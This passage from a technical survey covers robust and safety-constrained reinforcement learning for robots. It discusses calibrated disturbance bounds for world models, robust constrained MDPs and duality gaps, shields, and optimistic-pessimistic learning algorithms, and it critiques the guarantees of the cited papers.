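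For some errors, the necessary bound also depends on how the system moves. An unexpected 4 kg load on the robot's back weighs about 39 newtons, which is less than the 50-newton bound in the walking test. But the load also resists acceleration, so once the torso accelerates upwards at more than about 2.7 metres per second squared, the load presses down with more than 50 newtons and the guarantee no longer applies. Li and colleagues suggest in the companion paper that extra forces at the points of contact could represent higher friction, but the designer would still have to work out how large those forces can become.

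### A bound that comes from data

For some systems, nobody can do this calculation. A robot arm that works from camera images may use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how the list will change. These numbers have no clear physical meaning, so a designer cannot use them to express a force limit.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let the adversary alter the world model's predictions. The model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the adversary can replace it with another distribution at most ε away, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The adversary must also choose latent states that resemble the training data, because otherwise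 it could produce physically impossible failures.

They set ε by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. For each of a set of recorded runs not used in training, the designer notes the largest distance between the model's prediction and what the next image showed. The designer then sets ε so that this distance is below it in, for example, 99 per cent of the runs. In a new run under the same conditions, the error will stay below ε throughout with a probability of at least about 99 per cent.

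Seo and Bajcsy checked this bound on a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle using only overhead images. The car moves at a speed of 1, and a disturbance changes its velocity by up to 0.3 along each axis. Because they knew the true physics, they could calculate which states were unsafe and compare the results with the filter's classifications.

| Size of ε | Unsafe states that the filter missed | Safe states that it flagged as unsafe |
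|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated value | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated value | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated value | 0.7% | 73.3% |

The filter missed more than a quarter of the dangerous states when the bound was halved and rejected almost three-quarters of the safe ones when it was doubled. In a further test, half of the 1,000 action sequences would have failed under the worst disturbance. The car failed in 21.8 per cent of runs with a filter that relied on the world model's average prediction and in 2.1 per cent with the calibrated filter.

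Their next experiment varied physical parameters. A simulated robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness changed from run to run, and the robot did not know their values. Seo and Bajcsy call these changes disturbances, but they are model errors in the sense used here. With one task policy, the filter with an adversary cut failures from 54 per cent to 19 per cent, while the filter without one, which relied on the average prediction, left them at 54 per cent. With another policy, failures fell from 42 per cent to 24 per cent with the adversary and to 40 per cent without it.

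To separate the effect of the physics from that of the task policy, the researchers also replayed 100 successful recordings under 20 physical settings each. Without a filter, 10 recordings avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 77 with the adversarial filter. The filter reduced the overall failure rate from 47 to 11 per cent, but the success rate rose only from 33 to 34 per cent. The filter mostly turned failures into unfinished tasks, as more than half of the filtered runs ended without success or failure because the robot ran out of time.

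The adversarial filter also helped when the physics never changed and the only uncertainty came from the world model's mistakes and what the images did not show. The first policy's failure rate was 39 per cent with the filter that used the average prediction and 18 per cent with the adversarial one.

The researchers had a real robot arm slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and they varied the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. The failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent. These results are direct evidence that an adversary with a calibrated bound can protect against unknown physical parameters. However, the block and egg experiments did not add outside pushes to those parameters, so they did not test both threats together.

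Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge limits to the calibration. The 99 per cent figure is an average over runs like the recorded ones, so it may be lower in a particular situation or after conditions change. The adversary is a network that may miss the worst case. It also cannot produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent, so a robot that has only handled dry spatulas gets no protection against an oily one.

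The agent's strength limits how large a disturbance it can safely withstand. If the disturbance on the moving object can reach 0.9 and the agent's braking 1, the object needs ten times the stopping distance it needs in calm conditions. If the disturbance can exceed 1, no state is safe. *Robustness guaranteed reinforcement learning under uncertainties* (2026) derives a necessary condition that relates the limits on the agent's actions to the size of the uncertainty. The method then increases the uncertainty during training up to a calculated maximum, to make the controller as robust as possible. The designer still has to show that the real model error and gusts together stay below that maximum.

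## Safety budgets under a set of possible models

DRAC aims at stepwise safety, but a designer may instead need cumulative safety, with a budget for the expected total cost. A *robust constrained MDP* requires the budget to hold under every model in an uncertainty set U. Write R(π, P) for the expected discounted reward of policy π if P is the true model, and C(π, P) for its expected discounted cost. The agent then has to

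maximise over π: min over P in U of R(π, P)

subject to: max over P in U of C(π, P) ≤ B

A solution guarantees a minimum reward and a maximum cost whichever model is true. The lowest reward and the highest cost may come from different models.

### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse a two-state system in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The system is retold here as a pump that is either running or resting. Each step of running earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of wear. While the pump runs, the agent can request a rest over an unreliable radio link. In the nominal model, the request succeeds with probability q = 0.5, but the true q may lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of rest, the pump always runs again. With a discount factor of 0.5,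 a pump that never rests has a total reward of 2 and a total wear of 2.

An uncertainty set is *(s, a)-rectangular* if it has a separate set U(s, a) of next-state distributions for each state s and action a, and the adversary can choose from each set independently. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) describe the order of play in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*. The agent chooses an action, the adversary sees it and chooses a distribution from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Grand-Clément's lecture notes treat such a problem as a two-player game.

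Rectangularity allows the designer to work out the worst case one state at a time. The guaranteed reward V(s) of a policy that takes action a in state s satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. If the agent always requests a rest while the pump runs, the two equations are

V(running) = 1 + 0.5 × min over q of [(1 − q)V(running) + qV(resting)]

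V(resting) = 0.5 × V(running)

Running is worth more than resting, so the adversary chooses q = 0.75. The designer can solve the equations by setting all values to zero and updating them repeatedly. V(running) then takes the values 1, 1.125, 1.328 and 1.377 and approaches 1.455. For wear, the designer replaces min with max. The adversary now chooses q = 0.25, and the worst-case wear is 1.778. To find the best policy without a budget, the designer also takes the maximum over the agent's actions in each state.

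The shape of U(s, a) affects how hard this is. Asadi and colleagues show that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds of policy improvement grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. Each round has to evaluate a policy against the adversary, and they give a fast, exact way to do this when the set limits either the largest change in any one probability or the sum of all the changes. If the set limits the Euclidean distance instead, exact evaluation is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem since it was posed in 1976. A designer who accepts a small error can avoid this difficulty by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, as in the pump example.

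### Putting both threats into one set

A rectangular set can cover both model error and disturbance. In the system introduced at the beginning, the next state is f(s, a; θ) + w. For each state and action, let U(s, a) contain every next-state distribution that some θ in Θ and some random or deliberate choice of w in W can produce. The adversary can then reproduce any true θ in Θ combined with any sequence of disturbances in W. A policy that meets its budget against this adversary therefore has joint robustness in the cumulative sense.

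Such a set can be larger in some states than in others. In the drone's corridor, with an error bound of 0.3 and a disturbance bound of 0.5, the drone's next position can vary by 0.5 in either direction from the middle line and by 0.8 at a wall. By letting the set vary, the designer avoids the loss caused by a constant disturbance bound.

The drawback of a rectangular set is that the adversary may choose a new θ at every step, even if the real θ is fixed. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel along a corridor and drives back, and each step uses 1 unit of the safety budget. On a level floor in still air, each leg takes 10 steps on average. The floor may have an unknown slope that adds up to 3 steps in one direction and saves as many in the other, and gusts may add up to 2 steps to each leg. In the worst real case, the round trip takes 24 steps on average, because the effects of the slope cancel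 out. With a rectangular set, the adversary can make the floor slope uphill in both directions, which raises the worst case to 30. A designer with a budget of 25 would then reject the policy even though it is jointly robust. Gusts alone don't cause this overestimate, because the wind really can slow the robot in both directions.

A *coupled* set would require the same θ everywhere, but the Bellman equation would no longer apply. The slope that is worst on the way out is best on the way back, so the designer cannot find the worst case for each leg separately and has to compare whole round trips for every possible θ. A computer can try many values of one unknown parameter, but 12 parameters with 10 values each give a trillion combinations. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that even evaluating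 a single policy is NP-hard without a structural assumption such as rectangularity.

Many researchers define the set as all distributions within some distance of the nominal one, rather than deriving it from physical bounds. The choice of distance then determines which threats the set covers. Ganguly and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form, this divergence is infinite if a model gives any probability to a next state that has zero probability under the nominal model. If the nominal model is a deterministic simulator, the set therefore contains only that simulator and covers neither a wrong mass nor a gust. The *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, can make the set too broad. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a balanced pole to any position with a probability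 of 0.1 at every step.

### When reward and cost have different worst models

The usual way to solve an ordinary constrained MDP is to put a price λ on cost, as DRAC does with its Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (cost − budget)

and the designer adjusts λ until the agent keeps to the budget. With a single model this is convenient, because the agent can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and solve an MDP without a budget. It also works in principle, because *strong duality* holds provided that some policy stays strictly within the budget. This means that the best penalised value, at the least favourable price, equals the reward of the best policy within the budget.

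With a set of models, the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost have to be calculated under different models, so no single reward function combines them. Ma and colleagues use their two-state system to prove that strong duality can fail. Suppose the pump has a wear budget of 1.9, and the agent requests a rest with probability x in every running step. The agent's guaranteed reward is 4/(2 + 0.75x), because the adversary makes the pump rest as often as possible. The pump's worst-case wear is 4/(2 + 0.25x), because the adversary then makes it rest as seldom as possible. The wear stays within the budget if x is at least 0.421, so the best guaranteed reward is 1.727.

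No value of λ leads the agent to this policy. As x goes from 0 to 1, the penalised value falls throughout if λ is below about 2 and rises throughout if λ is above 3. In between, it falls and then rises, so its maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1. If λ is below 2.45, the agent never requests a rest and exceeds the budget. If λ is above 2.45, it always requests one, which keeps it within the budget but guarantees a reward of only 1.455, about 16 per cent less than the best policy. At λ = 2.45, the two ends tie with a penalised value of 1.755. The duality gap is the difference between this value and the best policy's guaranteed reward of 1.727.

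The gap here is only 0.027, much smaller than the reward the agent loses. Narrowing the range of q to between 0.4 and 0.6 shrinks the gap to 0.008, but an agent that always requests a rest still guarantees about 17 per cent less reward than it could. A small gap is therefore no evidence that a multiplier method will find a good policy. But Ma and colleagues point out that an algorithm may still converge to the best policy when there is a gap, because its updates to the policy and the multiplier may happen to lead there.

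The gap of 21/22 printed in their paper is not real, because it corresponds to a wear budget of 1, which the agent cannot meet. Meeting it would require requesting a rest with a probability of 8, and the lowest wear the agent can guarantee is 1.778. Their formulas are correct for budgets that the agent can meet, and they give the figures above for a budget of 1.9.

### Drawing a policy at the start of each episode

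Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, restore strong duality by redefining a policy as a random choice from a list of deterministic policies. The agent draws one at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its guaranteed reward and worst-case cost are then averages over the list, so the designer can achieve any weighted average of two policies' values. Strong duality follows if at least one available policy stays strictly within the budget, a requirement known as *Slater's condition*.

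For the pump, the agent should always request a rest in 45 per cent of episodes and never in the others.

| When the agent requests a rest | Guaranteed reward | Worst-case wear |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| In 42.1% of running steps, at random | 1.727 | 1.900 |
| In every running step | 1.455 | 1.778 |
| In every running step of 45% of episodes | 1.755 | 1.900 |

The last policy earns exactly the penalised value that no policy could reach before, but it meets the budget only on average over the draws. In 55 per cent of episodes the agent never requests a rest, and the wear is then 2, whichever model is true. This is acceptable for a pump that runs through thousands of episodes, but not if the budget has to protect a different patient in each episode. Ma and colleagues object that drawing a policy in this way redefines the problem. Their counterexample concerns the standard problem,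 in which a policy may randomise at every step.

The problem is still hard even with strong duality. Zhang and colleagues set up a repeated game in which one player picks the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and the other adjusts the multiplier. The agent's final list contains the policies from all rounds. The game converges if the first player can always find the best deterministic policy, which is hard for a general uncertainty set. Reward and cost still have separate worst-case models, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no Bellman-style update that takes the best action in each state can handle the combination in general. Their efficient method covers *R-contamination* sets, in which the adversary chooses the next state freely with probability R and the system otherwise follows the nominal model.

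### Three methods without a price

Ma and colleagues avoid the price altogether. Their method, *rectified robust policy optimization* (RRPO), evaluates the worst-case reward and cost of the current policy in each round and then does one of three things:

- If the cost exceeds the budget by more than a small tolerance, it changes the policy to reduce the worst-case cost.
- If the cost is acceptable but the reward falls clearly short of the best value recorded so far, it changes the policy to raise the worst-case reward.
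- If both are acceptable, it stores the policy and records its reward as the new value to beat.

CRPO, an earlier method for ordinary constrained MDPs, also switches between increasing reward and reducing cost, but it keeps no record of the best policy. Its policy can oscillate near the budget limit, which for the pump would mean repeatedly crossing x = 0.421. RRPO can still oscillate, but it returns the best acceptable policy it has found.

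Ma and colleagues guarantee that after T rounds the reward falls short of the best by at most the sum of two terms. The first is of order 1/√T, and the second is proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between two models in the set. The bound on overspending the budget has the same form. More training reduces only the first term. For the pump, c is 0.5, so the second term may be large. A designer who widens the set to cover both model error and disturbances gets a weaker guarantee. The original version of the paper omitted the second term, and reviewers' comments revealed the mistake. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a method trained only on the nominal model should satisfy a bound of the same kind. The theorem therefore does not show that robust training helps, and the case for RRPO rests on its experiments.

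In one of these, an agent crosses a 4-by-6 grid with obstacles. CRPO learned the shortest path, on which the agent hits obstacles if the floor is slippery, while RRPO learned a longer and safer one. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the cost counted every step above a set speed. When the researchers raised gravity by 20 per cent, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO. On a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on energy use, a robust method without a budget earned the most reward but broke the limit, and RRPO earned more than a robust multiplier method. The grid experiment tested only a disturbance, in the form of steps that may slip, and the Mountain Car experiment tested only a model error, in the form of wrong gravity.

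Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, showed that a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck even when the designer knows the right penalty weight. The change that improves the worst-case reward can be exactly the opposite of the change that reduces the worst-case cost, so the two cancel. In their example with two models, such a method gets stuck at a policy whose penalised cost is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) above the minimum. For γ = 0.9 this gap is about 1.7, where the total cost before any penalty cannot exceed 10.

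Their remedy is the *epigraph form*. The designer sets a target y for the reward and looks for the policy that minimises the larger of two numbers:

max{ y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − budget }

If the minimum is zero or less, some policy reaches the target y within the budget, so the designer raises y. Otherwise, the designer lowers it. Either way, the range of possible targets halves. For the pump, a search between 1 and 2 finds that 1.5 is achievable, 1.75 is not, and 1.625 is, and it converges on 1.727. At each step, the method improves only the larger number, so it never adds two opposing changes together.

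Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this finds a policy within ε of the best after roughly 1/ε⁴ evaluations, which would have been the first such guarantee for robust constrained MDPs. They have since withdrawn the result in an erratum, because the proof relied on an identity that is false in general and the search can end at a local minimum. The erratum also reports a proof that finding a policy within ε of the best is NP-hard even if the set is (s, a)-rectangular. Rectangularity therefore makes it easy to check a policy against a budget or to find the best policy when there is no budget, but finding the best policy that meets a budget remains hard.

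Ganguly and colleagues drop the search over targets. They restate the problem in terms of cost, so that the agent minimises a main cost J₀ while keeping a second cost J₁ within the budget B, and both stand for worst-case values. Their method minimises

max{ J₀/λ, J₁ − B }

for a single large λ. As long as the agent overspends noticeably, the second number is larger and the method reduces the overspending. Once the agent is within the budget, the first number is larger and the method reduces the main cost.

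The pump mainly loses time to resting. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in the paper gives λ = 40. The best policy under this objective requests a rest in 39 per cent of running steps, for a guaranteed reward of 1.743 and a wear of 1.906. The policy slightly exceeds the budget, as the theory allows. To prevent the excess, Ganguly and colleagues tighten the budget by a margin ξ and assume that the best policy leaves at least this margin unused. The pump violates this assumption because its best policy uses the entire budget.

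Ganguly and colleagues claim that, if ξ is known, the method finds a policy within ε of the best in about 1/ε² rounds without exceeding the safety budget. If ξ is unknown, they claim it takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds and exceeds the budget by at most ε. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Kitamura and colleagues' erratum, since each round needs only an evaluation that is fast for many rectangular sets. The two results cannot both be right unless the proof of NP-hardness depends on cases that Ganguly and colleagues exclude. A designer should not rely on the guarantee until someone resolves the conflict.

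The new method's practical advantage does not depend on the theorem. On four small tasks, it took between 49 and 177 seconds. The epigraph method took about two to four times as long with a discount factor of 0.9, and about three to six times as long with 0.995. The epigraph method's search over targets is also sensitive to noise. If one noisy evaluation wrongly rejects a target, the search permanently discards the half of the range that contains the answer. On a cart-pole task with neural networks, Ganguly and colleagues' method was the only one they tested that kept to its budget. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends methods without Lagrange multipliers to budgets on the average cost per step over an unlimited run.

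### A risk measure instead of an adversary

All these methods have to find the worst model for each policy they consider. Queeney and Benosman avoid this by giving the agent a probability distribution over models. At every step, the agent combines the predictions of the possible models using a *risk measure*, which gives extra weight to the bad ones. It does this for both reward and cost.

One of their risk measures, the *Wang transform*, moves from the ordinary average at η = 0 towards the worst case as the setting η grows. Suppose the pump's q is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with equal probability. With η = 0.75, the weights on the worst, middle and best values are about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.12. The agent then plans as if q were 0.37 for wear and 0.63 for reward.

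| Treatment of the three models | Rest requests | Reward planned for | Wear if q is really 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 21% | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 28% | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Worst case | 42% | 1.73 | 1.90 |

The risk-averse agent gives up less reward than the worst-case agent, but it exceeds the budget of 1.9 if the least favourable model is correct.

Queeney and Benosman prove that their problem is equivalent to one in which an adversary can change the models' probabilities within limits set by the risk measure. The agent therefore has a robustness guarantee without training against an adversary. It also needs data from only one training environment, whereas domain randomization needs a simulator with adjustable parameters. This matters when the only available environment is a real robot, on which adversarial pushes would be dangerous.

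The equivalence applies to the problem, not the training method, and the difficulty that Ma and colleagues found remains. Strong duality can still fail because reward and cost use different weights, as the values of 0.63 and 0.37 show. The agent also applies the risk measure separately at every step, as if a new model were drawn each time. It therefore again treats a fixed mass as one that can change, which makes it too cautious in cases like the sloping corridor.

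### Shields that track a violation budget

All of the methods above can let the agent exceed its budget during training. A *shield* prevents this by restricting which actions the agent may choose, both while it learns and afterwards. Earlier shields with formal guarantees generally required exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) constructs a shield for a set of possible models. Its budget limits the probability of ever violating a safety rule, such as "never fall", whereas a cost budget limits the expected number of steps in violation.

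The designer first uses a version of the robust Bellman equation to calculate, for every state, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee from there against the adversary. During operation, the shield tracks the remaining violation budget. With each action, the agent must also assign a budget to each possible next state, and that budget must be at least the minimum calculated for that state. The shield allows the choice only if the expected next budget under the worst model does not exceed the current budget.

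Suppose a robot's probability of falling must not exceed 0.05. A shortcut leads onto ice with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and once on the ice even the most careful policy may fall with a probability of 0.1. Everywhere else, including on a longer detour, the robot can avoid falling. In the worst case, always taking the shortcut gives a fall probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which exceeds the budget. The shield therefore lets the robot choose the shortcut at random with a probability of up to 5/6, since 5/6 × 0.06 = 0.05. If more data lowers the upper bound on the probability of reaching the ice to 0.4, the robot may always take the shortcut, with a fall probability of up to 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 once it is on the ice.

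Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the shield allows a policy if and only if it is safe for every model in the set. An earlier shield for sets of models was also safe but blocked some safe policies. The new shield avoids the conflict between worst models because only safety has to hold in the worst case. The agent maximises its reward in the real environment, where it learns by trial and error.

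The shield needs prior data, from earlier runs or a simulator, on the parts of the system that affect safety. From this data the designer calculates, for each transition probability, a range that contains the true value with a chosen confidence. In the experiments, the shields remained safe in environments whose probabilities were unknown, and the agent's reward improved with more data. A shield that used only the best estimate of each probability could violate the safety rule.

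Prior data from the real robot can protect it against both threats, because the estimated probabilities then reflect its true mass and the usual pattern of gusts. If the data comes from a simulator with the wrong mass, however, the ranges shrink around the wrong values as the data grows. Ranges calculated from calm days offer no protection in a storm. The proof also applies to changing winds, because it allows the adversary to choose a new distribution at every step based on everything that has happened so far. But to cover such winds, the designer has to widen the ranges by a bound on how far the wind can shift the probabilities, and samples of past weather cannot supply that bound.

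## Learning the model while an opponent disturbs it

A shield depends on data collected beforehand, but an agent can instead learn its model on the system itself while an opponent supplies the disturbances. Uncertainty about the model then shrinks with each episode, while the disturbances can remain just as strong. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) uses this idea in RH-UCRL, an algorithm that maximises reward without safety limits. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) adds a safety budget, giving RHC-UCRL. Ganguly and Ghosh had also worked on the previous section's method with a single large λ.

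### The set of plausible models

Both algorithms assume that the next state is

s′ = f(s, a, w) + noise

The agent picks the action a, the adversary picks the disturbance w within fixed limits, and the noise is random and independent across steps. The function f is fixed but unknown to the agent. Each episode lasts H steps, then the system resets to the same starting state.

After each episode, the agent fits a model to all the data so far. For any s, a and w, the model gives a prediction μ of the next state and its epistemic uncertainty σ. The model is *calibrated* if, with high probability, f is within βσ of μ in every state and episode, where β is a safety factor. The *plausible models* are all the functions within this distance of μ, so if the model is calibrated, they include f with high probability.

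Suppose the model predicts that a drone will be 0.3 metres from the middle of a corridor, with σ = 0.1 and β = 2. The plausible predictions run from 0.1 to 0.5 metres. If more flights reduce σ to 0.01, this range narrows to between 0.28 and 0.32 metres. The extra flights don't change the largest gust, and the agent still has to prepare for it.

To find the best or worst plausible model, the agent uses an auxiliary policy η:

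plausible model = μ(s, a, w) + β × η(s, a, w) × σ(s, a, w)

Each entry of η lies between −1 and 1. In the example, η = 1 puts the drone at 0.5 metres and η = −1 puts it at 0.1. Curi and colleagues call η a *hallucinated* control because it is an extra input that the real system does not have. Choosing a model now means choosing an input, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search the set of models.

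### An optimistic agent and a pessimistic opponent

For an agent's policy π and an adversary's policy ν, let R⁺(π, ν) be the highest expected total reward under any plausible model and R⁻(π, ν) the lowest. Before each episode, RH-UCRL picks the π that maximises

min over ν of R⁺(π, ν)

and then the ν that minimises R⁻(π, ν) for that π. Optimism leads the agent to try policies that might work. If one of them fails, the new data rule out the models that favoured it. Pessimism does the same for the adversary, which tries the disturbances that might do the most harm.

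In one experiment, the adversary chose the mass of an inverted pendulum, and its exploration proved important. Curi and colleagues included a version of the algorithm whose adversary relied on average predictions. That adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the agent performed poorly at other masses.

Both policies then run on the real system, and the agent records the adversary's actions along with its own. This is demanding because the designer must be able to produce whatever disturbance the adversary chooses. Curi and colleagues give the example of a car learning to brake, where the designer would have to change the road surface on command. A test rig with a motor that pushes the robot would work, but a drone flying outdoors would not, because the designer cannot control the wind.

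When training ends, RH-UCRL returns the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate. The proof bounds the *robust regret*, which is the sum over all episodes of the gap between the best achievable worst-case reward and the worst-case reward of that episode's policy.

### What the tests of RH-UCRL covered

Curi and colleagues tested RH-UCRL on six simulated robots in three settings. In the first, the adversary applied forces, for example to the torso of a walking robot. In the second, each action had a 0.3 probability of coming from the adversary instead of the agent. In the third, the adversary chose the robot's mass, which for most robots ranged from 0.001 to 2 times the normal value. RH-UCRL trained for 200 episodes, and several of the rival methods trained for 1,000.

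For the tests with forces, the researchers froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes, a stronger test than DRAC faced. On the inverted pendulum, only RH-UCRL's policy withstood the new adversary. Two other methods had learned to balance the pole against their training opponents but failed against the new one. In the tests with different masses, RH-UCRL's reward stayed nearly constant on every robot except the two-legged walker.

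In a further test on a pendulum, the adversary could change both gravity and mass, but these are parameters of the model. No test combined an unexpected mass with outside forces. During training, though, the agent faced both model error and external disturbance, because it had to learn the physics from scratch while the adversary disturbed it.

### A penalty for exceeding the budget

RHC-UCRL adds a second total that the agent must keep within a limit. Ganguly and colleagues write it as a "utility" that must not fall below a minimum, which is equivalent to a cost K that must not exceed a budget B. The constraint has to hold for every adversary policy ν. Since the worst adversary for reward may differ from the worst for cost, strong duality can fail here as it does for robust constrained MDPs. The algorithm therefore maximises

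min over ν of [ R(π, ν) − λ × max{0, K(π, ν) − B} ]

with a large, fixed λ. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, this penalty gives no credit for unused budget. If a policy stays within the budget against every adversary, the penalty is always zero, and the objective is simply the policy's worst-case reward. If a policy can exceed the budget by some amount, it loses λ times that amount, so it can only win if it gains at least that much reward.

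For the pump from the previous section, which has a wear budget of 1.9, the best policy under this objective has a worst-case wear of 1.915 with λ = 10 and 1.902 with λ = 100. The corresponding guaranteed rewards are 1.765 and 1.73. The best policy within the budget guarantees 1.727, and an ordinary multiplier could not get this close to it.

One round of RHC-UCRL works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all recorded steps and work out the plausible set.
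2. Choose the agent's policy by maximising the penalised objective, using the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost for each pair of policies.
3. Choose the adversary's policy by minimising the same objective against the agent's new policy, this time using the lowest plausible reward and the highest plausible cost.
4. Reset the system, run both policies on it for H steps, and record every state and both players' actions.

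### The two bounds

Ganguly and colleagues bound the robust regret and the total violation over T episodes. The violation of an episode is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it does not. A cheap episode therefore cannot make up for an expensive one, as it can under a common looser measure. With high probability, and apart from constant factors,

regret ≤ (Lᵣ + λLᵤ) × βᴴ × Cᴴ × H^1.5 × √(TΓ)

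violation ≤ Lᵤ × (1 + α) × βᴴ × Cᴴ × H^1.5 × √(TΓ)

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| T | Number of episodes |
| Γ | How hard the system is to learn: the largest total squared uncertainty the model can meet in T episodes |
| β | Width of the plausible set; it grows slowly with T |
| C | How fast a small error in the state can grow from one step to the next |
| H | Number of steps in an episode |
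| Lᵣ, Lᵤ | How strongly the reward and the safety total react to small changes in state and action |
| α | An allowance for the fact that λ is finite |

Both bounds are meant to be *sublinear*, meaning the total grows more slowly than T, so the average per episode falls towards zero. For some common families of smooth functions, Γ and β grow only logarithmically or slightly faster.

The factor Cᴴ comes from comparing the real run with the run the agent predicted. After the first step, the two can differ by at most 2βσ. Each later step can multiply the existing gap and add a new error of the same kind. If the gap doubles at each step, an error of 0.001 per step can add up to about 1 after ten steps.

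For long episodes, this makes the bounds too large to be useful as numerical limits. C is always larger than 1 plus the steepest slope of f, and that slope is at least 1 for the cart and pole, because a cart that starts further to the right also ends up further to the right. C is therefore above 2, and in an episode of 500 steps Cᴴ exceeds 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, while the true violation per episode cannot exceed a few hundred units of cost. RH-UCRL's regret bound has the same factor.

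Some of this growth may be due to the method of proof. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) analyses Gaussian noise separately from a broader class of noise. With Gaussian noise, two slightly different predictions of the next state give overlapping distributions of outcomes. The difference in expected future reward then depends on the single-step error relative to the noise, and errors do not have to multiply along the whole run.

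The factor α hides a slower rate. It stands for an extra violation of up to about M/λ per episode, where M is the highest possible reward, and this term does not shrink as the model improves. Written out, the bound on the total violation is of the order of

T × M/λ + Lᵤ × βᴴ × Cᴴ × H^1.5 × √(TΓ)

Ganguly and colleagues set λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2. The first term of the violation bound then grows as T^(1−κ), which is faster than √T, and the λ in the regret bound makes regret grow as T^(1/2+κ). Their stated condition for sublinear regret leaves out the effect of this λ, so it is not quite sufficient. A larger κ reduces violation but increases regret. At κ = 1/4, both totals grow as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Halving the average violation then takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the √T rate that the printed formula appears to give.

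### Violations while the agent learns

A sublinear total still permits many violations, and they happen on the real system. With the constants set to 1, a total of T^(3/4) over T = 10,000 episodes allows 1,000 units of violation, so the agent could exceed its budget by one unit in every tenth episode.

The cause is the optimism in step 2. The agent may try a fast policy as long as the policy stays within the budget under one plausible model. The linear agent of Dean and colleagues instead had to be safe under every model it could not rule out, but it needed error bounds before it started, and its excitation used up part of its safety margin. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also proves sublinear regret for a calibrated model while the agent satisfies its constraint throughout learning. Its setting has no opponent, since the next state depends only on the current state, the agent's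 action and noise.

Without such prior knowledge, some violations are unavoidable. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies an agent that does not know in advance which of its S states are dangerous. The algorithm treats every state as safe until it has evidence otherwise. It also works backwards from known dangers to find states where every action risks leading to one. Its total violation over T steps grows as √(ST), and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in general. If every dangerous state exceeds the safety limit by a clear margin, the total stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

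Another weakness of RHC-UCRL's guarantee is that it measures violation only against the adversary the algorithm played, while the original constraint must hold against every adversary. A short argument that the paper does not give narrows this gap. Suppose some other adversary could make the agent exceed its budget by v. The adversary in step 3 could have chosen the same policy, for a penalty of at least λv. It will choose a different policy only if that is at least as harmful overall, and it can gain at most M by cutting the reward. The excess it causes under the pessimistic estimate must therefore be at least v − M/λ. That estimate differs from the real cost only through prediction errors, which the theorem already bounds, so the worst-case violation grows at the same rate, provided that the algorithm finds the best adversary exactly.

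In practice, a neural network has to find the adversary, so this proviso may fail. M/λ can also be large. In the CartPole experiment, M is 500 and λ is 30, so even a perfect adversary could gain more by toppling the pole than by making the agent exceed its budget by 16 units.

### Earlier work with opponents and constraints

Ganguly and colleagues say that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first work on safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicit adversarial dynamics. This is hard to reconcile with the constrained zero-sum Markov game that Li and colleagues published in 2023. Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier algorithm for learning one policy robust to attacks on both reward and safety. DRAC differs from RHC-UCRL in that it defines safety at each step and has no bound on violations during learning.

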